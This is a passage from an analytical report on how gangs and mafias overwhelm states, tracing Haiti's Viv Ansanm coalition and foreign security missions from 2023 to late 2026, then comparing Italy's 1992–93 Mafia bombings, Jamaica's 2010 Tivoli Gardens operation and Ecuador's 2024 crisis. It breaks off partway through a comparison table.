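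The foreign force took longer. The United States and Mexico proposed it in October 2022, but no country had agreed to lead it. The Council approved it only in October 2023, after Kenya volunteered, and a legal challenge in Kenya then held it up. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Haiti's *Interim report* (2024), this delay, the stalled political transition and the limited effect of sanctions let the gangs act freely.

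None of the force's officers had been deployed by the end of 2023. Deploying them earlier might not have solved the problem, since Haiti's gangs had survived 13 years of UN peacekeeping, but the officers would have faced two alliances still at war with each other.

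## Haiti: the joint attack of 2024 and the fight to reverse it

Before dawn on 29 February 2024, gangs from G9 and G-Pèp, which had fought each other for years, jointly attacked targets across Port-au-Prince. Prime Minister Ariel Henry left for Kenya that day to finish arranging the foreign police mission. The attack kept him from returning, and within two weeks he agreed to resign.

### Why the truce failed in 2023 and held in 2024

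The two alliances first announced Viv Ansanm on 22 September 2023, while Henry was in New York asking the UN Security Council to approve the mission. They promised to stop harming civilians and told residents of their districts to go back to their daily business. Da Rin, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, thinks the alliances hoped to persuade a Council member with a veto to block the mission. The pact collapsed within days, and the Council approved the mission on 2 October.

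A truce was risky for both alliances because a gang that moved its gunmen from the front line to attack the police left its own streets open to rivals. Each alliance had to trust the other not to take advantage. But the leaders kept in touch, and in late 2023 people who regularly spoke to them told Crisis Group that the rivals were ready to reunite if the foreign mission began to look likely to deploy.

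ACLED found that the gangs began to put their rivalries aside only after the joint attacks had succeeded. There were 78% fewer armed clashes between gangs from March to August 2024 than in the previous six months. The two alliances may have come to trust each other in a way that promises had not achieved, because each had seen the other attack the police and both had gained from it. GI-TOC's *Viv Ansanm* describes a habit of cooperation that grew over the following months. It dates the coalition to 29 February 2024, which is reasonable because the pact had not worked before then.

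Peace between the gangs was also profitable, because it freed gunmen for extortion and for fighting the state. ACLED recorded gang violence in nearly 100 neighbourhoods in and around the capital between March and August, up from about 80 in the previous six months. Gangs' direct attacks on civilians fell by 16%, perhaps partly because many people had already fled. The truce was never complete. In September 2024 members of two gangs fought in the suburb of Delmas, allegedly over the result of a football match.

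### Guy Philippe, the Kenyan mission and an absent prime minister

Henry had promised to hand over power to an elected government on 7 February 2024. As the date approached, Guy Philippe made the loudest call for his removal, urging a "peaceful revolution". Philippe was a former police commander who had helped lead the uprising that drove Aristide from power in 2004. He had later served six years in an American prison for laundering drug money, and the United States had deported him to Haiti in November 2023. The protests did not force Henry out, and on the evening of 7 February he announced that he would stay until he could hold elections.

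Philippe admits to ties with gangs, and he later proposed a three-person ruling council, which he would chair, and an amnesty for gang members. The gangs therefore had a reason to like him. His failure may have convinced them that protests would not remove Henry, but this is speculation, and Da Rin reports no link between Philippe and the planning of the attack three weeks later.

There is better evidence that the Kenyan mission was a trigger. A Kenyan court had held up the deployment in January, and Henry was going to Nairobi to sign an agreement that would satisfy the court. Crisis Group's sources had expected this kind of progress to bring the gangs back together. On the day of the attack, Chérizier, the G9 leader, said only that the coalition wanted to stop Henry from returning. According to the same sources, the gangs also wanted to frighten off Kenya and other countries considering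 sending police.

Henry's absence gave the gangs an unusual opportunity, because they could keep him out of the country by closing an airport. The effect of his absence is hard to separate from that of the mission, since he was abroad trying to arrange the mission both times the gangs announced their alliance. The mission seems to explain why the gangs joined forces, and his trip seems to explain why they did so that week.

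### Police stations, prisons, port and airport

The gangs attacked more than a dozen police stations, the police academy and the police headquarters, and they looted and burned the house of the police chief, Frantz Elbé. An officer told Crisis Group that the force was struggling to respond on several fronts at once, as happens in enforcement saturation. Some of his colleagues had stopped coming to work after gangs posted videos of officers being murdered and mutilated. ACLED counted 48 violent incidents at police stations and government buildings between March and August, up from 16 in the previous six months.

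On 2 March gangs overran the country's two largest prisons, both in the capital, and freed more than 4,700 inmates, equal to about two-fifths of Haiti's recent prison population. The escapees included several well-known gang members and many people who had never been convicted. Dimitri Hérard, a former head of presidential security, escaped from the main penitentiary. GI-TOC cites press reports that he has since helped train the 5 Segond gang to fight the police.

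After several attacks on the main container port, people broke into its warehouses and took food and medical supplies. By 21 March the gangs controlling the port held about 260 containers that belonged to relief agencies. Only a few tankers loaded fuel at the Varreux terminal in those weeks, and gangs blocked it again for several days between April and May.

Airlines stopped flying to the capital's international airport on 4 March. GI-TOC dates the closure from 3 March to 20 May, about 11 weeks. Gangs already controlled every road out of the city, so the only safe way to leave was by helicopter, which cost more than $10,000. Six in ten hospitals across the country stopped working, mostly because supplies had run out and staff could not get to work.

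In under a week the raids drove more than 15,000 people from their homes. By 21 March the capital had over 160,000 displaced people, including those who had fled earlier fighting. The UN's migration agency put the national total at 362,000 in March and more than 578,000 in June, a rise of about 60%.

Between April and May, before any Kenyan officers had arrived, the police retook the airport and the fuel terminal. Gangs could close the city's most important places for weeks, but they couldn't keep all of them. By June the gangs had moved from daily attacks across the capital to attacks on chosen targets, such as police convoys and smaller jails.

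### Henry's resignation

Henry tried to fly home from Kenya but had to land in Puerto Rico. On 11 March the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of 15 states, held an emergency meeting in Jamaica with other governments, and Henry joined by video link. The American government had reportedly asked him to accept a new transitional government and resign. Late that night he announced in a video that he would step down once a transitional presidential council had taken office and named a new prime minister. The council took over in late April.

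Henry fell partly because he lost the foreign support he had depended on since 2021. That support was already weakening. At a CARICOM summit in the last days of February, just before the attack, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda said Henry had to go. Henry offered only to hold elections by the end of August 2025, a year and a half away. The attack left the unpopular prime minister unable to return to Haiti, and his foreign backers then gave up on him. A leader with an elected parliament and a loyal army might have survived the same attack.

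### Why the gangs did not form a government

Foreign governments and Haitian parties designed the new council partly to keep the gangs out. The Jamaica agreement barred anyone who had been charged with or convicted of a crime, was under UN sanctions (as Chérizier was), or had publicly opposed the foreign mission. Philippe, who was not part of the talks, got nothing. But his  ​ally Jean Charles Moïse, a left-wing politician, was invited to nominate a council member, and people involved in the negotiations told Crisis Group they hoped this would eventually open a channel to the gangs.

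The gangs also lacked most of what a government needs. They could stop a prime minister from landing, but they could not make other countries recognise a replacement or send him aid. GI-TOC's interviews suggest that few people genuinely backed them, even though Chérizier presented himself as an enemy of the rich and apologised for the harm the gangs had done, and some gangs handed out food and small sums of cash. Residents of some enclaves did see their local leader as a protector.

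It is less clear that the gangs wanted to govern. Chérizier talked of bringing down the whole political system, and in April 2024 gangs attacked the National Palace to disrupt the council's installation. But a gang leader who lives off tolls and ransoms benefits more from a weak state than from running it. When the next prime minister, Garry Conille, called on the gangs to lay down their weapons, some said they were open to talks. A gang leader under UN sanctions called for negotiations again in July 2025. These overtures look like attempts to get an amnesty or a deal rather than government posts.

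Some gangs may now want local office. In November 2026, Marta Hurtado, a spokeswoman for the UN human rights office, reported that the leader of the Brooklyn gang in Cité Soleil had allegedly drawn up a list of candidates for municipal posts. Two residents who denounced the scheme were shot dead.

The state could plainly no longer contain the gangs' spread across territory. The gangs had less influence over policy. They removed the prime minister but did not stop the foreign mission he had asked for.

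### The Kenyan-led mission

Kenya suspended its plans the day after Henry's announcement, arguing that conditions in Haiti had fundamentally changed, but its first police officers deployed in June and July 2024. The mission was short of money from the start. Kenya had estimated the cost at $600 million, and in March 2024 the UN fund for the mission held about $11 million, although the United States had pledged $300 million. About 430 personnel had arrived by late September, according to Global Issues' *UN rights office calls for more action to combat ‘senseless criminality’* (2024). AP's *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026) reports that the mission reached only about 1,000 of a planned 2,500 personnel and had no power to arrest anyone.

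Its arrival encouraged the Haitian police to fight more, and clashes between gangs and security forces killed over 100 people in July 2024. ACLED found that this had not made the gangs retreat or split. On 3 October the Gran Grif gang killed at least 115 people in Pont-Sondé, a town in Artibonite, allegedly because residents had sided with a self-defence group and refused to pay extortion. In one week of November, violence in the capital killed at least 150 people and drove about 20,000 from their homes, according to a HaitiLibre report on a briefing by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief.

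Most observers considered the mission a failure by the time it ended in October 2025. Experts cited in *Foreign forces are headed to fight Haiti's gangs* (Humayun, 2026) think it could never have succeeded because it was short of people, money and equipment. That makes it a poor test of whether a foreign force can defeat the gangs. The estimated share of the capital under gang control rose from about 80% in mid-2024 to 90% in early 2026, though the first figure again included areas where gangs only had influence.

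### Drones and contractors

In March 2025 the Haitian government began attacking gangs with drones carrying explosives. It had help from Vectus Global, an American security company founded by Erik Prince, who had earlier founded the military contractor Blackwater. Vectus leads a task force under the prime minister's office, and about 200 private contractors work in Haiti, according to a Haitian Times article reproduced in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026).

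The UN's sanctions experts concluded in early 2026 that the gangs' advance in the capital had slowed. They credited nearly a year of drone strikes, more intense police work and the self-defence groups, according to AFP's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown*. The three overlapped, so nobody can tell how much of the slowdown was due to the drones.

The gangs adjusted, and their leaders stopped appearing in public and on social media. Groups that had lost ground in the city centre moved to the outskirts and the countryside. When security forces followed them, fewer people were left to hold the areas already retaken. When the police attacked the gangs' road tolls, the gangs tightened their control of the offices where Haitians collect money sent by relatives abroad. Some gang members dressed as police to rob and kidnap people.

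In remarks quoted by the Miami Herald, Türk told diplomats that drone strikes had killed at least 559 people, including 11 children, by mid-September 2025. He thought most of the strikes were probably unlawful. Gangs offered to pay for the funerals and medical care of civilians hit by the strikes, which gave them a way to win some goodwill.

### Who has been killing whom

In *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach* (2026), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) attributed at least 1,424 deaths between March 2025 and mid-January 2026 to gangs, 3,497 to security forces' operations against gangs, and 598 to self-defence groups. Operations against gangs therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths, though news reports often attribute all of Haiti's conflict deaths to gangs. Those killed in these operations include gang members as well as bystanders.

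The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), published by BINUH, the UN's political office in Haiti, records at least 5,915 people killed in 2025. In the last three months of that year, security operations accounted for 62% of those killed or injured, gangs for 32% and self-defence groups for 6%.

The proportions have changed over time. The table combines the human rights office's figures with BINUH's for the third quarters of 2024 and 2026. The 2024 figures come from AFP's *Haiti's murder rate rose from July to September* (2024), and the 2026 figures from The Rio Times' *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (2026). The Rio Times' newsroom is partly automated, but the article's total matches the one the UN announced.

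| Period | People killed | Gangs' share | Security operations' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 1,223 | 47% | 45% |
| March 2025–mid-January 2026 | 5,519 | 26% | 63% |
| July–September 2026 | 1,167 | Over 45%* | Over half* |

*\*Share of people killed or injured. The other rows give shares of people killed.*

The UN reported 1,247 deaths for July to September 2025. The overall toll was therefore about 1,200 in the third quarter of each of three years, even though the government, the foreign forces and the gangs all changed how they fought over that time.

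BINUH classed more than 16% of the victims of security operations in the third quarter of 2026 as having no gang ties. It is often hard to tell who belongs to a gang in a district where gangs force children to join. In August, fighting with security forces in Gressier, west of the capital, killed at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 whom a gang had forcibly recruited. BINUH also recorded 44 executions or attempted executions involving police officers between July and September, up from 14 in the previous quarter.

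### The Gang Suppression Force

On 30 September 2025 the Security Council voted to replace the Kenyan-led mission with a larger Gang Suppression Force. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained. The Council authorised 5,550 personnel, 50 of them civilians, and gave the force the power to arrest suspects, which the Kenyans had lacked. A new UN office supplies the force with food, fuel, transport and medical care, but contributing countries still rely partly on donations to pay their personnel.

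Diario Libre's *Fuerza contra pandillas afirma que ya opera en Haití para apoyar seguridad* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the force's special representative, Jack Christofides, expected the first contingents in April and full deployment by October. The first team, from Chad, arrived around the start of April. By 1 October ACLED counted about 1,500 officers. Later in October, Christofides told the Security Council that he had more than 2,000 personnel from six countries, according to Haitian Truth's *Kraze Barye And 400 Mawozo Attack El Salvador Soldiers In Haiti*. Even by his count, the force was still below two-fifths of its authorised size.

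An operation in Artibonite shows the limits of a small force. On 28 September 2026, the force's officers cleared a toll post that a gang called Kokorat San Ras ran on a road in Gros-Morne. Three people died in the clash, and the gang then killed residents in retaliation. María Fernanda Arocha, an ACLED analyst, concluded that security forces could now enter areas under threat from gangs but found it much harder to hold them.

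### The ambush of October 2026 and the Salvadoran troops

On 18 October 2026 gangs attacked an armoured vehicle with gunfire and explosives in Croix-des-Bouquets, just outside the capital. It was carrying four Salvadoran aviation technicians from the Gang Suppression Force. The men got out of the burning vehicle and disappeared, and Haiti's government later said the gangs had abducted them. Members of the Chen Mechan gang began the ambush and 400 Mawozo, a stronger gang from the same area, joined in, according to the Miami Herald's *Salvadoran troops land in Haiti aboard Pentagon plane*.

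El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, had crushed his own country's gangs with mass arrests that drew accusations of human rights abuses. On 22 October he sent 100 special forces soldiers to find the technicians. More followed, some on an American military aircraft, and by mid-November El Salvador had 2,000 to 2,500 troops in Haiti. The Gang Suppression Force had taken more than six months to gather about that many people.

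| Force | Authorised or planned | Deployed | Share deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan-led mission, September 2024 | 2,500 | About 430 | 17% |
| Kenyan-led mission, later strength | 2,500 | About 1,000 | 40% |
| Gang Suppression Force, 1 October 2026 (ACLED) | 5,550 | About 1,500 | 27% |
| Gang Suppression Force, later in October 2026 (Christofides) | 5,550 | Over 2,000 | At least 36% |
| Salvadoran troops, November 2026 | No published limit | 2,000–2,500 | – |

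The Salvadorans mostly operate outside the UN-authorised force, under an unpublished agreement with Haiti. They helped to recapture the national stadium and destroy a powerful gang leader's home, according to Arab News' *UN urges forces in Haiti to use deadly force only as last*. ACLED estimated in November that their operations had killed more than 100 people, at least 26 of them civilians. Many Haitians cheered the Salvadorans on. El Salvador said it would take its troops home once it had rescued the technicians, who were still missing in mid-November.

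Officials worried that the many separate forces in the same streets would shoot at one another. In November, Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up an office to keep them apart, according to ABC Color's *Haití carece de un plan estratégico para enfrentar a las bandas armadas* (2026), which reports on a Crisis Group study based on about 110 interviews. Experts complained to the researchers that foreign governments and American contractors were still setting most of the priorities. Crisis Group also found that nobody had a plan for when the foreign forces left. It said the UN-authorised force aimed "to weaken, not dismantle" the gangs, as quoted in AP's *Experts warn Haiti needs to prepare for exit of foreign forces*.

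The Haitian police are eventually supposed to take over. They had no more than 8,000 active officers in 2025, and since that October the government has added more than 3,200 recruits, partly by cutting training from seven months to under four. Crisis Group found collusion with gangs at every level of the force. It attributes much of this to gangs forcing officers to choose between taking bribes and being killed, as Escobar did in Colombia. Junior officers earn about $300 a month before deductions. Some sell guns and ammunition from police stores to the gangs.

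### Fighting inside the coalition

Viv Ansanm began to split in 2026, at least in the north-east of the capital. The gangs 400 Mawozo, Chen Mechan and Taliban fought two other members of the coalition, Pierre VI and Terre Noire. They were competing for extortion money and other illegal income in the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac, which includes parts of Cité Soleil and Croix-des-Bouquets. At least 542 people died in the fighting, about as many as gang wars killed in the whole country in 2022, according to the UN Secretary-General's report of July 2026. Gang members also raped at least 176 women and girls, and at least 18,000 people fled.

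In 2024 ACLED expected the coalition to last as long as its members faced a foreign force together. But the clashes in the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac intensified in the same months that the Gang Suppression Force began operating, so a common enemy was not enough to keep the coalition together. The new force may have looked too small to frighten the gangs. The drones and police raids may also have left them with less money to share, although that is harder to show.

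After the ambush, when every force in the country was going on the offensive at once, Da Rin warned that a larger threat could still bring the rivals back together, Estos Días' *Bukele despliega 100 militares en Haití para rescatar a cuatro militares secuestrados* reports. In May 2026, during the infighting, an ACLED analyst still called Viv Ansanm the most powerful gang coalition in Haiti.

### The position in early December 2026

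Gangs still control most of Port-au-Prince and part of Artibonite. Earlier in the year police secured government buildings and universities around the Champs-de-Mars, the square near the National Palace, but the Secretary-General called such gains "partial and fragile". BINUH reported that gangs gradually regained a foothold in Bel Air and La Saline, two central neighbourhoods that police had driven them out of. As of August, around 1.49 million Haitians were displaced, more than twice as many as in June 2024.

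The security forces report steady success, but they are the source of almost all the details. The police claim to have killed at least 54 suspected gang members in Martissant, at the southern entrance to the capital, on 19 and 20 November without losing an officer. They have not said which areas they retook, and The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) found no independent count of the dead.

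On 2 December the Gang Suppression Force raided Sarthe, a district north of the international airport. The force said it killed one gang member, seized two guns and detained 40 suspects, and that one of its members was wounded, according to Diario Libre's *Un miembro de la fuerza multinacional herido y un pandillero muerto* (2026). The force has been fighting around the airport for weeks to make it safe for normal use. The United States still bans its airlines from flying there.

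The transitional council's term ended in February 2026 without an election, and Fils-Aimé has governed with his cabinet since then. He refuses to negotiate with the gangs. Infobae's *La violencia armada deja casi 4.600 muertos en Haití* (2026) reports that Haiti planned to vote in August 2026 and that the election is now due in July 2027. The Gang Suppression Force's mandate runs out on 31 March 2027, more than three months before the election.

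## States that faced similar pressure: Italy, Jamaica and Ecuador

In Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti, politicians were doing business with criminals well before containment failed. Such ties are an early sign of breakdown only if they are less common in countries where containment holds, and finding that out requires studying those countries too.

Studying only the countries where containment broke down cannot show whether ties between politicians and criminals are a useful warning sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 countries have rich and violent criminal groups, that containment breaks down in three of them, and that politicians in all three had been working with the criminals. If politicians in 24 of the other 27 countries did the same, containment broke down in three of the 27 countries with such ties. That is 11%, barely more than the 10% for the whole group, so the ties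 are almost useless as a warning. If politicians in only three of the other countries had such ties, containment broke down in half of the countries with ties, and the warning is a good one.

Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how this mistake misled political scientists. Many had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments repressed labour and economies grew fast, and had concluded that repression helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from one to four for labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, more repression went with faster growth. Across the developing world there was no such relationship, because slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often.

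Some researchers apply the rule against choosing cases by their outcome less strictly. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree that choosing cases this way can bias a study, but they think critics sometimes misunderstand what a study is trying to explain and which cases it should use for comparison. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* argues for reconsidering the rule when researchers are still forming a theory. On that view, researchers can reasonably look for possible causes in the three failures, as long as someone then checks those causes against other countries.

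Italy, Jamaica and Ecuador allow a rough check on which conditions cause a state to break down. If a condition was present in one of them and the state still held, that condition is not enough on its own. Three cases are too few to show how common any condition is, and these three are famous because the violence there was so bad.

### Italy: bombs against the prison rules

Italy in 1992 and 1993 is the closest match to Colombia. The bosses of Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian Mafia, had long relied on friendly politicians and lenient appeal judges to keep them out of prison. That protection failed in January 1992, when Italy's highest court upheld most of the convictions from the "maxi-trial", a mass trial in Palermo that the magistrates Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino had helped to prepare.

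On 12 March gunmen killed Salvo Lima, a Sicilian politician whom the bosses had expected to protect them. On 23 May a bomb under the motorway at Capaci, outside Palermo, killed Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards. On 19 July a car bomb in Palermo killed Borsellino and five bodyguards.

The government used Article 41-bis of the prison law to isolate Mafia prisoners from one another and from the outside world. Isolation threatened the bosses much as extradition threatened Escobar, because a boss who cannot get messages out of prison cannot bribe a judge or run a business. The government also sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily, and in January 1993 the carabinieri, Italy's militarised police, arrested the Mafia's leader, Salvatore Riina.

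In 1993 the Mafia took its campaign to the mainland. A bomb in Florence killed five people on 27 May, according to L'Indipendente's *Trattativa Stato-mafia* (2023). On the night of 27 July, another bomb killed five people in Milan, and two more damaged historic churches in Rome.

Italy, like Colombia, faced violent lobbying. Prosecutors said the Mafia offered to stop the massacres if the state reopened the maxi-trial, softened the laws against organised crime and relaxed the prison regime, according to a judgment of Italy's highest court (Corte di Cassazione, 2023).

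### The alleged negotiation with the Mafia

In the summer of 1992, officers of the ROS, the carabinieri's special operations unit, opened a channel to Riina through Vito Ciancimino, a former mayor of Palermo with ties to the Mafia. Prosecutors later argued that the officers had invited the Mafia to name its terms and had helped convey its threats to the government. Italians call the alleged bargain the *trattativa*, or negotiation.

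The main evidence that the Mafia gained something is that in November 1993 the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let 334 isolation orders under Article 41-bis lapse. In 2018 a Palermo court ruled that the Mafia's threat had led him to do so. It convicted three ROS officers, including Mario Mori, the unit's former deputy commander. It also convicted Marcello Dell'Utri, an associate of Silvio Berlusconi, over a threat to Berlusconi's government in 1994.

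An appeal court acquitted all four in 2021. It accepted that the officers had dealt with the Mafia and that the threat had reached the government in 1993. But it found that the officers had wanted to prevent more massacres, and had hoped to exploit a split among the bosses to get the most dangerous ones arrested. The court called their initiative ill-advised but not criminal. It found no certain proof that Dell'Utri had passed the threat on to Berlusconi as prime minister.

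The final ruling came in April 2023. In its press statement, the Corte di Cassazione confirmed that Mafia leaders had tried to coerce three successive governments by threatening more massacres. But it cleared the officers of any part in the crime and upheld Dell'Utri's acquittal. It also reduced the offence against the first two governments to an attempt, so the time limit for punishing two mafiosi had passed.

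The judges objected to the appeal court's reasoning about the evidence, part of which was that nobody else could have done what the officers allegedly did. They answered that ruling out other explanations cannot make up for a complete lack of positive proof, according to a press cutting reproduced by Messina Antiusura (2023). They also held that the appeal court had not applied the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to L'Indipendente's *Trattativa Stato-mafia sono uscite le motivazioni della sentenza di Cassazione* (2023). An association of relatives of the Florence victims called the ruling "manifestly illogical".

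Officers did talk to an intermediary of the Mafia, but the courts found no crime in it. The rulings leave open why Conso let the orders lapse. He told a parliamentary commission in 2010 that he had acted alone and had hoped to avoid more bombings. If that is true, the Mafia won a concession through the bombings without any negotiation. The concession was small, since the isolation regime and the maxi-trial convictions survived.

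Italy shared several conditions with Colombia. The Mafia had political allies, a strong leader who could organise a joint campaign, and a specific policy it wanted changed. But the Italian state could still convict bosses and keep them in prison. A government that gave way would also have had little public support. Extradition was unpopular in Colombia, but few Italians outside the Mafia had reason to want easier prison conditions for its bosses.

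The four deadliest bombings killed 21 people. The bombings stopped after police arrested Giuseppe and Filippo Graviano, two of the bosses behind the mainland attacks, in January 1994. The arrests explain this more simply than a secret bargain would, though they do not rule one out. The response also restricted civil liberties, because Italy made the isolation regime permanent in 2002 and still uses it.

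### Jamaica: the prime minister's constituency

Jamaica's case resembles Haiti's more than Colombia's. Its two main parties had long relied on gang leaders, called dons, to deliver votes in poor districts of Kingston known as garrison communities. The dons took over some of the state's functions there. Tivoli Gardens, the best-known garrison, was a stronghold of the Jamaica Labour Party. Edward Seaga, a former prime minister, represented it in parliament for decades, and by 2009 its member was Bruce Golding, then the prime minister.

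The don of Tivoli Gardens was Christopher "Dudus" Coke, whose father had led a gang there in the 1980s. In August 2009 the United States asked for his extradition on drug and firearms charges. Golding's government held up the request for about nine months, arguing that the evidence included phone intercepts that Jamaica had not lawfully shared. His party also hired an American law firm to lobby against the request. Golding admitted in May 2010 that he had approved this. The scandal nearly ended his career, and he agreed to let the extradition go ahead.

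Coke therefore gained a nine-month delay without a bombing campaign. The delay seems to have resulted from political ties, although the legal objection may also have had some merit. An official inquiry later recommended changes to Jamaica's extradition law, according to *Amend Extradition Act, urges West Kingston Commission* (Campbell, 2016).

Hundreds of gunmen gathered to defend Coke and barricaded the district. The government declared a state of emergency on 23 May. The next day, a force of 800 soldiers and 370 police officers went in, according to Amnesty International's *Jamaica* (2021), a statement on the inquiry's findings. Coke escaped, but police arrested him on 22 June, and he was in the United States within days. An American court later sentenced him to 23 years in prison.

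The inquiry, led by a former chief justice of Barbados, reported in June 2016 that 69 civilians had died. Jamaica's Public Defender, an official who investigates complaints against the state, had counted 74 civilians and one soldier dead. The inquiry identified at least 15 possible extrajudicial killings, while Amnesty International's *Jamaica* (2011) had reported more than 40 alleged ones. The inquiry could not obtain evidence on every alleged killing by the security forces, partly because investigators had processed the scenes late and badly.

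The army also fired 37 mortar rounds at three open spaces in the district. Its officers said they wanted to keep women and children indoors and stop gunmen from using them as shields. Barrett (2016) reports in *Never again* that homes stood less than 550 metres from the target area, although international guidelines call for 700 metres. The inquiry called the mortar fire reckless and named two people the rounds had probably killed. Nobody had told the police commissioner, who shared command of the operation, that the army planned to use mortars.

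Security forces detained more than 4,000 young men, and the inquiry ruled the detentions unlawful. The economic cost to Jamaica exceeded $250 million. By 22 June the security forces had recovered only 87 firearms in West Kingston, although hundreds of gunmen had defended the area.

Before the assault, state forces could not enter Tivoli Gardens and stay, so by that test containment over territory had broken down there, though not in Jamaica as a whole. As in Haiti, politicians had sponsored an armed group that had its own income and controlled its own streets. But Jamaica had an army, and Haiti had almost none. Coke's men were defending one district, while Viv Ansanm attacked across a capital. The Jamaican government could also respond to pressure from voters and Washington by turning against a don who had helped its own party.

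Jamaica's other institutions kept working too. In July 2010 Parliament refused to extend the state of emergency for another month, according to an Amnesty International timeline. The inquiry could question commanders in public and recommend that some never lead such operations again. It had less effect on the police, who accepted no responsibility for any civilian death. In 2017 an internal police review cleared the officers, according to Global Voices' *Jamaica police review absolves officers in Tivoli Gardens incursion* (2017).

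An earlier operation in the same district, in July 2001, killed at least 27 people, including two members of the security forces, but the garrison survived. That failure is probably why the 2016 inquiry looked beyond policing. It urged politicians to stop giving dons state and party resources, according to The Gleaner's *West Kingston Report* (2016), and called for the state itself to provide services in the garrisons.

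### Ecuador: prisons, a television studio and a declaration of war

Ecuador lies between Colombia and Peru, the two largest producers of cocaine, and traffickers ship much of the drug through the port of Guayaquil. Ecuador's gangs grew powerful inside its prisons. Prison massacres killed 459 people between 2021 and 2023, according to Confirmado's *Homicidios bajan en América Latina, pero Ecuador alcanza su nivel más violento*, which summarises research by InSight Crime. In August 2023 gunmen murdered a presidential candidate, Fernando Villavicencio.

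In early January 2024 the authorities discovered that Adolfo Macías, known as "Fito", was missing from his prison in Guayaquil. He led Los Choneros, one of Ecuador's two largest gangs. President Daniel Noboa, who had taken office less than two months earlier, declared a state of emergency. Inmates in several prisons rose up and took more than 100 guards and staff hostage. On 9 January armed men burst into the studio of TC Televisión, a Guayaquil channel, during a live broadcast and held its staff at gunpoint.

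Police retook the studio that afternoon and arrested 13 people. The same day Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict", which let him use the armed forces against 22 gangs he called terrorist organisations. Soldiers entered the prisons, and within a week the hostages were free.

These attacks came seven weeks before Haiti's gangs shut down Port-au-Prince, and in both countries armed groups struck several places at once. But Noboa was in the country, had just won an election and commanded a functioning army. The gangs could not stop him from governing. The attacks probably helped him by winning public support for harsher measures.

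The declaration settled little, as Ecuador's homicide figures show. The figures cover murders, femicides, contract killings and other intentional killings, according to the Observatorio Ecuatoriano de Crimen Organizado's *Boletín anual de homicidios intencionales en Ecuador 2025* (2026). The table combines totals from Diario Libre's *Ecuador cierra 2025 como su año más violento* (2026), The Rio Times' *Ecuador's Crackdown Didn't Stop A 30% Rise In Killings* and Infobae's *Ecuador registra 23 asesinatos diarios* (2026) with annual rates from El Espectador's *Ecuador no va mejor, como dice Noboa* (2026).

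| Period | Homicides | Rate per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8,248 | 47.25 |
| 2024 | 7,063 | 38.80 |
| 2025 | 9,216 | 50.91 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,619 | – |
| January–June 2026 | 4,145 | – |

Killings fell by 14% in the year of the declaration, then rose by 30% to a record in 2025. They fell by about a tenth in the first half of 2026, but it was still the second most violent first half-year on record.

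ACLED blames part of the rise in 2025 on the government's capture of several top gang leaders, including Macías. It argues that such arrests split gangs into factions that then fight one another. In Manabí, a coastal province where Los Choneros were strong, the rival gang Los Lobos expanded quickly after his capture. The timing fits ACLED's explanation, but the gangs were already fighting over drug routes, and nobody knows how many people would have died had Macías stayed free. At the end of 2025, ACLED thought violence would probably keep rising in 2026 unless one gang became dominant or the state secured the prisons and the worst-hit districts, but the national total has fallen so far.

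The fall in killings is uneven. In the first two months of 2026, they dropped by 17.6% in Guayaquil but rose by a third in the capital, Quito, according to Expreso's *Homicidios bajan en Ecuador, pero la violencia se redistribuye* (2026). In El Oro, a province on the Peruvian border, they rose by about 62% in the first half of the year. Analysts think pressure on the coast pushed some gangs elsewhere. ABC Color's *Un menor fue asesinado cada 13 horas en Ecuador* (2026) reports that killings of minors rose by 12% in the first nine months, even as the national total fell.

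In the latest national count, police recorded 483 homicides between 17 September and 13 October 2026, according to Teleamazonas' *El 58,18 % de homicidios en Ecuador* (2026). That is about 18 a day, down from 23 a day in the first half of the year. But the count covers only 27 days, and a night curfew was in force for about half of them. The government ordered another curfew in five provinces for the first ten days of November, saying gangs were still fighting over territory.

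The outcome in Ecuador is still undecided. The gangs have not dictated national policy. In April 2024 Ecuadorians voted to allow the extradition of their own citizens, which Colombia's constitution had banned in 1991, and the government later extradited Macías to the United States. The state's hold on its institutions is less secure. Prosecutors arrested judges, police officers and a former head of the prison service in a corruption case in December 2023. Riots killed at least 75 prisoners in 2025, after the army had taken charge of the prisons, so it is doubtful that the state controls every prison.

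Ecuador therefore shares several conditions with the countries where containment failed, including corrupt officials, a large income from cocaine and gangs that control territory. But it still has an elected government and armed forces that obey it. Keeping the gangs in check has harmed both soldiers and civilians. Eleven soldiers died in an attack during an operation against illegal mining in 2025, and much of the country has lived under repeated states of emergency. In December 2024 an air force patrol in Guayaquil detained four boys aged 11 to 15, and investigators later found their burned bodies. The state's ability to keep control of its prisons and the worst-hit districts after the soldiers leave will be a better test of containment than the next homicide total.

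## What came before each breakdown

Criminals had allies in government in all six countries, including those where the state held out, so these ties alone are almost useless as a warning sign. Other conditions varied more. The table compares seven conditions at one moment in each country: in Colombia, the summer of 1989, before the Extraditables declared "total war"; in Guinea-Bissau, Vieira's return to power in 2005; in Haiti, the eve of the joint attack; in Italy, the spring of 1992; in Jamaica, May 2010; and in Ecuador, the first days of 2024.

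"Partly" means a condition held only in some places or institutions, or had begun to lapse. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Condition | Colombia | Guinea-Bissau | Haiti | Italy | Jamaica | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal income large relative to state resources | Unclear | Yes | Probably | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Enforcement weakened beforehand | Partly (courts) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly (one district) | Partly (prisons) |
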